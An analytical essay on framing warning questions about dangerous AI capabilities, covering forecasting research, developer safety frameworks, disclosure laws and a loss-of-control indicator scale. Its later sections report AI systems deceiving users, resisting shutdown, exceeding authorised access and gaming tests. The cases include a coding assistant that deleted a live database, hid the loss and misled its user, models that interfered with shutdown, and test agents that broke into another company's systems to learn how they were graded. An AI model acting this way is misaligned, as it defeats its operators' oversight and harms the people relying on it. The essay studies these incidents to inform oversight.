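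Forecasting tournaments offer more direct evidence on how to word a question. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency paid university teams to forecast several hundred world events. Each question had to be precise enough about the event and deadline that everyone could later agree on the answer, so organisers could score every forecast and find out what improved accuracy. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) reported that less than an hour of training in probability made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate than an untrained control group in each of four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened.

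The tournaments' findings depended on precise questions, because nobody could have scored answers to vague ones. But the tournaments did not compare the two kinds of question, so they do not measure the benefit of precision itself. The forecasters also answered questions that others had chosen, so a team could have won while a disaster that none of the questions covered was developing. Precise wording may even encourage organisers to choose questions that are easy to settle by a deadline over more important ones.

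The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried to deal with that difficulty in a 2024 study. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly accurate forecasters about which future events would most change their minds about the risk from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. It then asked eight skilled forecasters how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

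This experiment comes closest of them all to testing whether people find better questions by starting from what they need to know. But only eight people judged the questions, and they were guessing how they would react to future answers. Popular questions on a public website are also an easy standard to beat, because many people choose them for fun. The result supports working backwards from a big question to observable signs, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone would then collect the answers or act on them.

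### Why failures cannot settle the matter

Most other evidence comes from studies of surprises. Abdalla and Davies remark that investigators examine failures more closely than successes because failures have worse consequences. Davis admitted that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a record of warnings that had worked, so analysts had to learn mostly from failure. Grabo pointed out that warnings are also hard to identify afterwards when they prevent an attack.

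An invented example shows how studying only failures can mislead. Suppose a service faces 100 dangers over several decades. It writes a clear question about 80 of them and gives timely warning of 60 (75%). It writes no question about the other 20 and gives timely warning of five (25%). Investigators who study only the 35 failures will find that the service had written a clear question in 20 of them, more than half, and might reasonably conclude that questions do no good. With different numbers, they could wrongly conclude that questions help.

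Hindsight causes a separate problem. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He gave some groups an ending to the story, different for each group and in most cases false. Participants who were given an ending tended to think it had been likely all along. It also changed which facts in the story they considered relevant.

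Investigators of a surprise also know the ending, though theirs really happened. They know which of many thousands of reports mattered, so they can easily write the question that would have picked those reports out. "Is Hamas rehearsing an attack on the border?" seems obvious now, but the officers on duty would have had to choose it from hundreds of questions that seemed equally reasonable, including many about Iran and Hezbollah. In a fair test, people would write the questions before the event and keep a record of those that led nowhere.

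Services could keep such records. Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) collected 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian strategic intelligence unit and compared them with what happened. The analysts were very good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was underconfidence. These results include successes and are more encouraging than a history of surprises would be, but they omit any event that the analysts never made a forecast about. The unit also did not use two different ways of setting questions, so the figures cannot show whether one is better.

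The answer also depends on what counts as success. Davis reports that in 1996 a group of American intelligence reformers proposed asking whether the country had been at the right level of readiness, instead of "were we surprised?" By that standard, a written question about a general danger could be useful if it caused somebody to prepare, even if nobody predicted an incident.

### Success by degrees

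Nikki Ikani, of Leiden University and the NATO Defense College, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures at all. A warning may reduce the damage without preventing it, or it may be accurate and never reach the person who needs it. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging each warning on three scales, each running from complete failure to full success:

- On the analytical scale, investigators ask how accurately analysts understood the threat, and whether they did so early enough and clearly enough for someone to act.
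- On the process scale, they ask how well the warning travelled through the organisation to the people it was meant for.
- On the political scale, they ask how receptive decision-makers were and how they responded.

Ikani applied the scales to warnings about COVID-19 in Britain, Russian interference in the 2016 American election and Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea, using 23 public records and other published material. Performance often differed from one scale to another within the same case. Doing better on one scale can mean doing worse on another. For example, an analyst who waits for firmer evidence may be more accurate but leave officials less time to respond.

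Scoring warnings on separate scales is more useful than a single verdict for judging intelligence requirements, because stating a question first could affect each scale differently. A good list of indicators might help analysts notice a danger sooner. Naming a user identifies who should receive the warning, which should help the process. An official who helped to write the question may be more willing to believe the answer, as Davis hoped, although an official who wrote a bad question may be harder to persuade that something else matters more. The committee's 1950 judgement on Korea would score fairly well on analysis and badly on process, since nobody could establish who had read it. For Rwanda, the low score would be on the political scale, at least once officials had the reports of mass killing.

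The scales don't remove the selection problem. Ikani chose the three cases to illustrate the method, and in all of them the threat was real. Investigators also need judgement to place a case on a scale, and they already know the outcome when they do so. But a service could use the scales to score every warning it issues, including those where no threat materialised, and record beforehand whether anyone had written a question about the subject. After some years it could compare the warnings that had a prior question with those that didn't. Colby's officers had started part of this in 1974, when they wrote down what they knew and what they expected to learn before the collectors began.

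## What do developers and governments already ask about dangerous AI capabilities, and who can answer?

Nobody has given the people who monitor AI a short list of questions like Colby's. The closest equivalents are the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, because each capability threshold implies a question. If a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, it has to ask whether its latest model can do that. Writing the thresholds as questions makes it easier to check what the company will do if the answer is yes, who decides, and by when.

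### The questions in developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains four thresholds. As questions, they would read roughly like this:

- Can the model significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe?
- Could a well-funded team use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind?
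- Do people rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely?
- Could the models replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or has the automation of research plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress?

The question about new weapons is fairly precise. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, a comparison with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, and harm at least comparable to COVID-19. Testers therefore know roughly whom to recruit and what baseline to use.

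The question about automated research has been harder to write. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers had taken "doubling" to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. The company meant the first. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, the pace has doubled when one year brings an 81-fold improvement, which would normally take two years.

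In July, Anthropic revised the definition again. The answer now stays no if AI is progressing at a steady pace, even if progress would be much slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that whatever was slowing research might continue to offset AI's help, so there would be no runaway acceleration. That reasoning is defensible, but an official who wants to know how much a company depends on its own models to build the next ones would have to ask a different question.

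OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. At the High level for biology, OpenAI asks whether a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. At the Critical level, it asks whether the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without human help. The Critical level for self-improvement has a "leading indicator", an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and a "lagging indicator", developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

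OpenAI keeps a second list for subjects where it is still working out how the harm would occur and how to test for it. These include nuclear and radiological threats, models that copy themselves, and models that deliberately do badly in tests. The list is a sensible place for dangers that nobody can yet turn into a precise question.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It also covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its framework five months earlier, to handle it through other policies. Anthropic tests its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but none of its four thresholds covers that ability. Anyone who relied on one company's list would therefore miss a danger that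 another company considers serious.

### What happens after a yes

The frameworks do better than most government priority lists at saying who decides and what follows, as this simplified comparison shows.

| Developer | Who decides the answer | What a yes leads to | When an answer is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards the company plans for itself, plus recommendations for the whole industry | On public release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks; in full every three to six months |
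| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | Before release |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a written argument that the model is safe before wide release | At regular tests, with an alert level set below the threshold |

Anthropic originally made a stronger commitment than it does now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

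Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, and its own are weaker. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. Finding that its own model is highly capable may therefore lead to a delay only if somebody can also answer questions about other companies' models.

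According to a 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the Critical thresholds. For dangers that seem important but affect no decision, the US Army advised working out what the command would do about them. That work is especially necessary for a question about an AI that can fully automate its own improvement.

The deadlines also allow more delay than they appear to. Anthropic's 30 days begin only when the company determines that an internal model poses much greater risks, and staff could use the model for months before then. But testing more often can make the tests worse. Anthropic once required a full round every three months and found that teams were rushing to test often instead of testing well, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

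Published answers also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. He also noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, had not used its new power to request an outside review of Anthropic's report.

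### What governments want to know

Government bodies are more independent than developers but ask vaguer questions. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, often before release, but depends on developers agreeing to give it access. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The underlying question is something like "How difficult a cyberattack can a model carry out by itself, and how fast is that changing?" This is a good question for strategic warning because officials who know the trend can start to strengthen the defences of hospitals and power companies before a particular model is released. But the institute did not name a level at which a minister would have to act.

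In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed one of its centres the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the centre to lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems and look for hidden malicious behaviour in them. These tasks imply the questions "Does this model have a capability that threatens the United States?" and "How do foreign models compare with ours?"

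The centre answered part of the second in September 2025, when it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It found that AI agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. An official choosing software for a government office could use that answer, but it would be less useful to someone deciding whether to stockpile a medicine, who needs to know what a hostile user could do with the model.

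At a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025, Xi Jinping said that China should build systems to monitor AI technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. He did not say publicly what questions those systems should answer. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, went further that July with a framework that sets "yellow lines" as early warning indicators and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. As far as the public record shows, Chinese developers are not required to follow it.

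All three governments have set up or called for bodies to monitor AI, but the developers have done more to link particular answers to particular actions. This is partly because a company has an obvious decision to make about whether to release a model, while a government may have a dozen possible decisions spread across as many departments, with no fixed date for any of them.

### Why even a precise question can be hard to answer

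Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, and judged that it could not.

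*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence from Anthropic's report. Participants used the model on a project about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals, both presumably safer stand-ins for weapons work. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage project and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth project said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model.

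No team's report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the originality of its small variations on existing work. It was very good at searching the literature and at computational analysis, but bad at judging which technical details mattered.

The feasibility score probably deserves more weight than the time saved, because the threshold is about whether a team could do without an expert. Someone who produces an unworkable plan in two days instead of fifteen still needs an expert. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. He described the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thought most of the resulting decisions were good.

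Anthropic does not set a fixed score. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or be too strict, and because its best tests changed so often. A fixed score can become meaningless when the test changes, but without one, a company can look at the results of a model it wants to sell and then decide which results would have been too dangerous. As a compromise, the company could write down before each round of tests which results would change its conclusion.

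Mowshowitz also expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, suddenly increasing what they can do. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The worry is reasonable, because if users discover a better way of working with a model after its release, the developer's earlier tests will not have included it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise lists, as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned AI, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

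So far the improvement has looked more gradual than sudden, and Anthropic's recent judgements show some of it. Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty". A record of only the yes-or-no answers would leave out these doubts. An official who needed two years to prepare hospitals would learn more from an estimate of when the answer is likely to become yes.

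The question about automated research has caused more open disagreement. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its model had reached the threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do in some form if the model had reached the threshold. This was a good way to handle the uncertainty, because the precaution was a small burden compared with the possible harm.

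METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. After also seeing material that Anthropic had not made public, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In November Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the automated-research threshold, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Anthropic could accept that estimate and still decide that the model had not crossed the threshold, since its definition requires overall progress to double. Mowshowitz and Anthropic may disagree more about what the question should have been than about the facts.

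### An answer about last year's models

A well-designed experiment can answer a question more convincingly than a panel of graders, but it takes longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use AI models or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from genetic material. Four people with AI (about 5%) and five with only the internet (about 7%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

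This is much better evidence about practical help than a written test, since people can know a procedure without being able to carry it out. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

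The participants did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models that the trial had not tested, so its results are no longer a good guide to current models. Anthropic now treats its leading models as able to meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. This does not contradict the trial, because the models are different and because the company bases its safeguards on the capabilities it cannot rule out.

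The trial is still useful as a baseline. If researchers repeated it with the same tasks and new models, officials could see whether the gap between the groups was growing. Researchers would have to begin each repeat before a particular model was ready, and the result would still describe a model that people had already been using for months. Officials deciding about a release next week would need a quicker, less reliable method.

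### Who has to tell whom

AI developers hold most of the evidence about dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for eleven months, Anthropic did not apply its biology filters to contractors' conversations with its models. The company disclosed this in its August risk report, along with the existence of an unreleased model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to sell. Nobody could have discovered either fact by testing the public product.

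Legislators have begun to require disclosure. GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act build on the companies' own frameworks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an authority. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and applies to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

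The incident rules cover events. In California, an incident could be a model theft that leads to injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a loss of control over a model that injures someone. It could also be a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A laboratory that learned from an ordinary test that its model could design a new pathogen would have no incident to report, and the 15-day or 72-hour deadline would not start unless an incident also occurred.

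But SB 53's reporting rules come closer to a standing question. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The internal reports matter for a model such as Model 2, which is never released to the public. Each developer still chooses its own tests and threshold, so an official might be unable to compare two companies' summaries even if both were truthful.

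Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which would make its answers more trustworthy but would not establish that those were the right tests. Anthropic's own policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but explicitly excludes the substance of the results.

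The European Commission has the strongest power to request information. Under the AI Act, it can request information from the provider of a general-purpose model, and must state the purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline, which are most of the parts of an intelligence requirement. If the documents are not enough, it can test the model itself. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

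Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their existing models has reached. This is unusually close to a warning requirement. It could give officials time to prepare, though a company might be reluctant to tell a regulator that its next model will be dangerous.

The Commission is less certain to use its powers before an incident. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, but this was after AI agents had got out of test environments. Investigating an incident requires different questions from watching for a capability. A company can use its records to find out how an agent got out, but somebody has to build a better environment and test the company's next model in it to find out whether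 that model could get out too.

On the whole, the American state laws oblige companies to report events and describe their own assessments, while the European rules allow officials to ask companies specific questions. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a national framework under which developers would disclose test results and risks continuously, report incidents, and bring in outside evaluators. This would give governments more information, but officials would still have to say which results would make them act.

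### A clearinghouse and a telephone number

In 2024, before any of these laws, researchers suggested two other ways to bring information to governments. One group proposed a clearinghouse for dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both harm and protection. A government coordinator would collect evidence from developers and outside researchers and pass important reports to the agencies able to respond. The proposal was based on how security researchers privately report a software flaw so that the maker can fix it before criminals learn of it. For example, if a developer found before release that its model could break into industrial control systems, the company and officials could first use the model to find and repair weaknesses in essential services.

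Many of the experts this group interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Developers who worry about liability might send the coordinator everything, while others might report nothing because they aren't sure a finding counts. A clearinghouse therefore needs good questions as much as a collection agency does. Otherwise its staff would have to sort thousands of reports without knowing which ones anyone needed.

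*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focused on people rather than test results. It described a hypothetical company whose AI was speeding up research about tenfold. Some employees were alarmed but did not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper recommended regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained operators, and inspectors based inside the companies, as there are at nuclear power stations. It also proposed an emergency unit to forecast capabilities, and written plans with triggers for activating them.

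A skilled interviewer can ask an engineer what has surprised the team lately, and may hear about a problem that no official had thought to include on a form. But employees may be loyal to the company or afraid of it, and each knows only a small part of the work, so their answers would be leads to check rather than proof of a capability.

The United States had begun to build a formal system for questioning developers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies training the largest models to report those models and their safety test results to the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers notify it every quarter about training such models, then answer the questions it sent them within 30 days. This would have let the government put its intelligence requirements directly to the people who knew the answers. President Trump revoked Biden's order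 on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

Parts of the 2024 ideas appear elsewhere. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which creates a kind of clearinghouse for companies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from the public as well as developers, and SB 53 protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. A draft American bill revives the idea of inspectors and would place government evaluators inside AI companies. There is no public sign that any government regularly interviews developers' staff in the way Wasil and colleagues recommended.

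Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report breaches of its safety policy. Because these employees see the unpublished details, they can notice if the public account is misleading. A government would learn of it only if an employee or the company chose to tell it.

### Models abroad and in secret

None of this helps much with a developer that doesn't cooperate and sells nothing in a country with reporting laws. If a Chinese company publishes a model for anyone to download, the American centre can test it, as it tested DeepSeek's, but by then copies are already in circulation. If the company keeps the model to itself, or a government builds one for its own military, outsiders can't test it and have no right to ask for test results.

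Analysts can get some clues from open sources, such as research papers, job advertisements, chip purchases and data centre construction. This evidence can show that somebody is able to train a large model, but it is little help in judging whether the finished model can plan a cyberattack or design a pathogen. To judge that, an intelligence service would need an informant, intercepted messages or access to the developer's own test results. These take time to arrange, as Colby's clandestine service pointed out, so someone would have to ask about a secret AI programme years before the answer was needed.

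The most important evidence may also come from outside AI. Anthropic cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic warns that access to frontier AI's unrestricted abilities could speed these programmes up. An intelligence service might learn that scientists in one of them had started using a model, perhaps one they had downloaded or stolen, but not know what the model could add to their work. The developer or a government testing institute might know what the model could add, but not know that the programme was using it. An official trying to judge the danger would need both pieces of information, and at present would have to ask for them separately.

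## How well do warning indicators carry over to AI?

Patton and Grabo chose their indicators to watch foreign armies. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) try to apply the same method to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published in February 2026. They cite Patton's 1959 article and set out signs that people may be losing control of an AI system. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They think even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority.

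Most questions in developers' safety frameworks are about what a person could do with a model. Loss of control requires looking for different signs, because it involves what a model might do without being asked.

### Seven indicators and a scale from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues keep the distinction between indicators and indications. Their indicators are behaviours of AI systems, and a documented case counts as an indication whether it occurred in an experiment or in everyday use. They propose seven indicators:

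- **Scheming:** a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to follow theirs.
- **Manipulation:** it finds and exploits vulnerable people, or places where oversight is weak.
- **Deception:** it systematically creates false beliefs, by misstatement or by leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or outside help beyond what its operator allowed.
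- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues the wrong goal, which happened to produce good results in training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** it gradually departs from safe behaviour as people use and update it.

Goal misgeneralisation is the least familiar of these. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had looked like learning to collect the coin.

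The report describes eleven kinds of evidence, mostly from experiments. Models have misled their operators, behaved differently when they appeared to be under test, and interfered with attempts to shut them down. According to the report, all seven indicators have already appeared, but its eleven descriptions don't mention one of them, unauthorised resource acquisition. In April, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), who also co-wrote the report, filled that gap in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They matched the indicator to Anthropic's account of a model that had sought access and resources people had deliberately withheld.

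The report also contains a warning scale, simplified here:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications, even in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in everyday use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or behaviour that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
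| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have broken down, corrections do not work and harm is occurring at scale, or a system has successfully pursued its own goals with effects that spread |

The authors decline to say which level the world has reached, because they consider that question beyond the scope of their research.

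### Danger or ordinary malfunction?

Some of the report's evidence has little diagnosticity, like the vanishing buses in the call-up example. Under goal misgeneralisation, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include a study that found security flaws in about 12% of some 7,700 files of AI-written code. These flaws matter to anyone who runs the software, but coding assistants learn from human code with similar flaws and would probably repeat them whether or not people were about to lose control of AI.

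Drift is an even broader category. It includes both chatbots that guess confidently when unsure, a common and fairly mundane fault, and recursive self-improvement, in which a system makes itself more capable by changing its own design or training. An analyst who recorded both as "drift" would learn very little. The institute has since started separate work on self-improvement, and Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish it from routine AI development.

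Interference with shutdown seems more informative, because people have little reason to expect it from a well-behaved system. In one set of experiments, a model interfered in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority over the task, some models interfered less often but did not stop completely, which suggests that conflicting instructions caused part of the original behaviour. The interference that remained is the better indicator, and an analyst with only the first figure would have overestimated the danger.

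Indicator names such as "scheming" and "self-preservation" also cause difficulty, because they imply a motive and collectors can usually see only an action. Verma and Tkeshelashvili acknowledge that control can fail even when there is no strong evidence that a model has coherent hidden goals. Their example is a model that shut down more computing jobs than its user had asked it to, which could be carelessness.

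American agencies have since written a definition that doesn't depend on motives. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. Two people who disagree about whether the model "wanted" something could still agree that such an incident occurred. This makes incidents easier to count, but the count still combines accidents with the early stages of something worse.

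Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that some definitions of loss of control include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced systems. It proposes dividing loss of control by degree into three categories: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. An analyst could then record a small failure without grouping it with a catastrophe.

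Even a serious incident can support two explanations. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test got access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that AI safety researchers largely saw this as a failure to give AI the right goals, which would get worse as agents improved, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw it as a company's failure to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that it was mainly a security failure, but they do not think anyone has solved the problem of controlling more capable agents.

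An analyst would expect an incident like this one under either explanation, so it does little to show which is right. Ramsey and Boerner's judges dealt with the same problem by scoring each indicator against several possibilities. A more useful sign would be similar incidents continuing after companies adopt the known methods of control, which Kapoor and Narayanan say would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That would make the safety researchers' explanation considerably more likely.

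### Which level does the evidence support?

The evidence in the report rules out Levels 0 and 1 because it includes an isolated incident in everyday use, which belongs at Level 2. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then made up records that hid the loss and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data. People discovered the problem and contained it quickly.

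However, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues assign three indicators to this case (deception, self-preservation and scheming) and describe both concealment and real damage. These are all conditions for Level 4 ("severe"). They separate the conditions with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether a case must meet all of them or only one. If one is enough, this incident, which affected a single database, raised the global level to "severe" in 2025. If the first four conditions go together, incidents must also be widespread, and this one does not qualify. They presumably did not intend the looser reading, since they also write that "hard evidence" of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist.

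The lower levels overlap too. Level 3 can apply when two indicators appear in the same system, and the report assigns two indicators to each of several laboratory findings. One experiment could therefore count as Level 1 because it took place in a laboratory and as Level 3 because it involved both deception and scheming.

On a sensible reading, the evidence in February fitted Level 2 or the bottom of Level 3, and the summer's incidents strengthened the case for Level 3. But they also exposed a weakness in the scale, which ranks behaviour in controlled tests as the least worrying kind, presumably because its designers expected such behaviour to stay within the tests. The OpenAI agents were taking a test when they broke into another company's systems, so a literal reader could still rate the incident "low". Kapoor and Narayanan admit a similar mistake, writing that they had paid too little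 attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili are understandably reluctant to name a level, because newspapers would probably quote the number without the reasoning behind it. They again gave no level in April, when they matched a particular model's behaviour to the indicators. But a warning scale is of little use until somebody applies it. Britain has a Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre to set its terrorism threat level, and nobody has a comparable job for this scale.

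Whoever set the warning level would need to decide whether it describes the world, one developer or one model, and what would bring it back down. A level for each developer would probably be more useful than one for the world, because an official could act on a particular developer.

### Does the scale warn early or record harm?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues modeled their scale partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels and an American scale for cyber incidents. The British levels indicate how likely an attack is, while the American scale grades how severe an incident is. Their own scale is closer to the American one, because it rises mainly when something has already gone wrong. Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that they based their levels on how incidents unfold, starting in research settings, then reaching everyday use and finally becoming widespread.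 The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening, so a warning that arrives at Level 4 may be too late.

The scale could still give early warning if small incidents come before large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan think this happened in 2026. Misbehaviour by agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and even the small harms provoked a fierce public reaction. That is a reasonable account of the year's incidents, but it is less reassuring about later systems. Agents that get better at hiding their traces will produce fewer visible incidents, so the level on the scale could fall as the danger grows.

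The number of incidents also depends on how much people use AI. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks in one year and cause ten incidents, then carry out ten million tasks the next year and cause fifty. The number of incidents has risen fivefold, but the rate per task has halved. New reporting laws could also raise the number, even if the agents haven't changed. Anyone who applies the scale should therefore consider the rate of incidents and how well people detect them. Detection may be getting worse. In December, Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that it had not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

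A model that fails less often can still pose more risk. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected organisations in April 2026, as apparently its best-aligned model so far and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili dislike the comparison because clients can choose not to climb, but they agree that a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. A useful scale would have to account for both how often failures happen and how much damage they could do.

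*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classifies incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be impossible, people have to invest in protection before an incident occurs, so they can't decide when to start by using a scale that only registers incidents after they happen.

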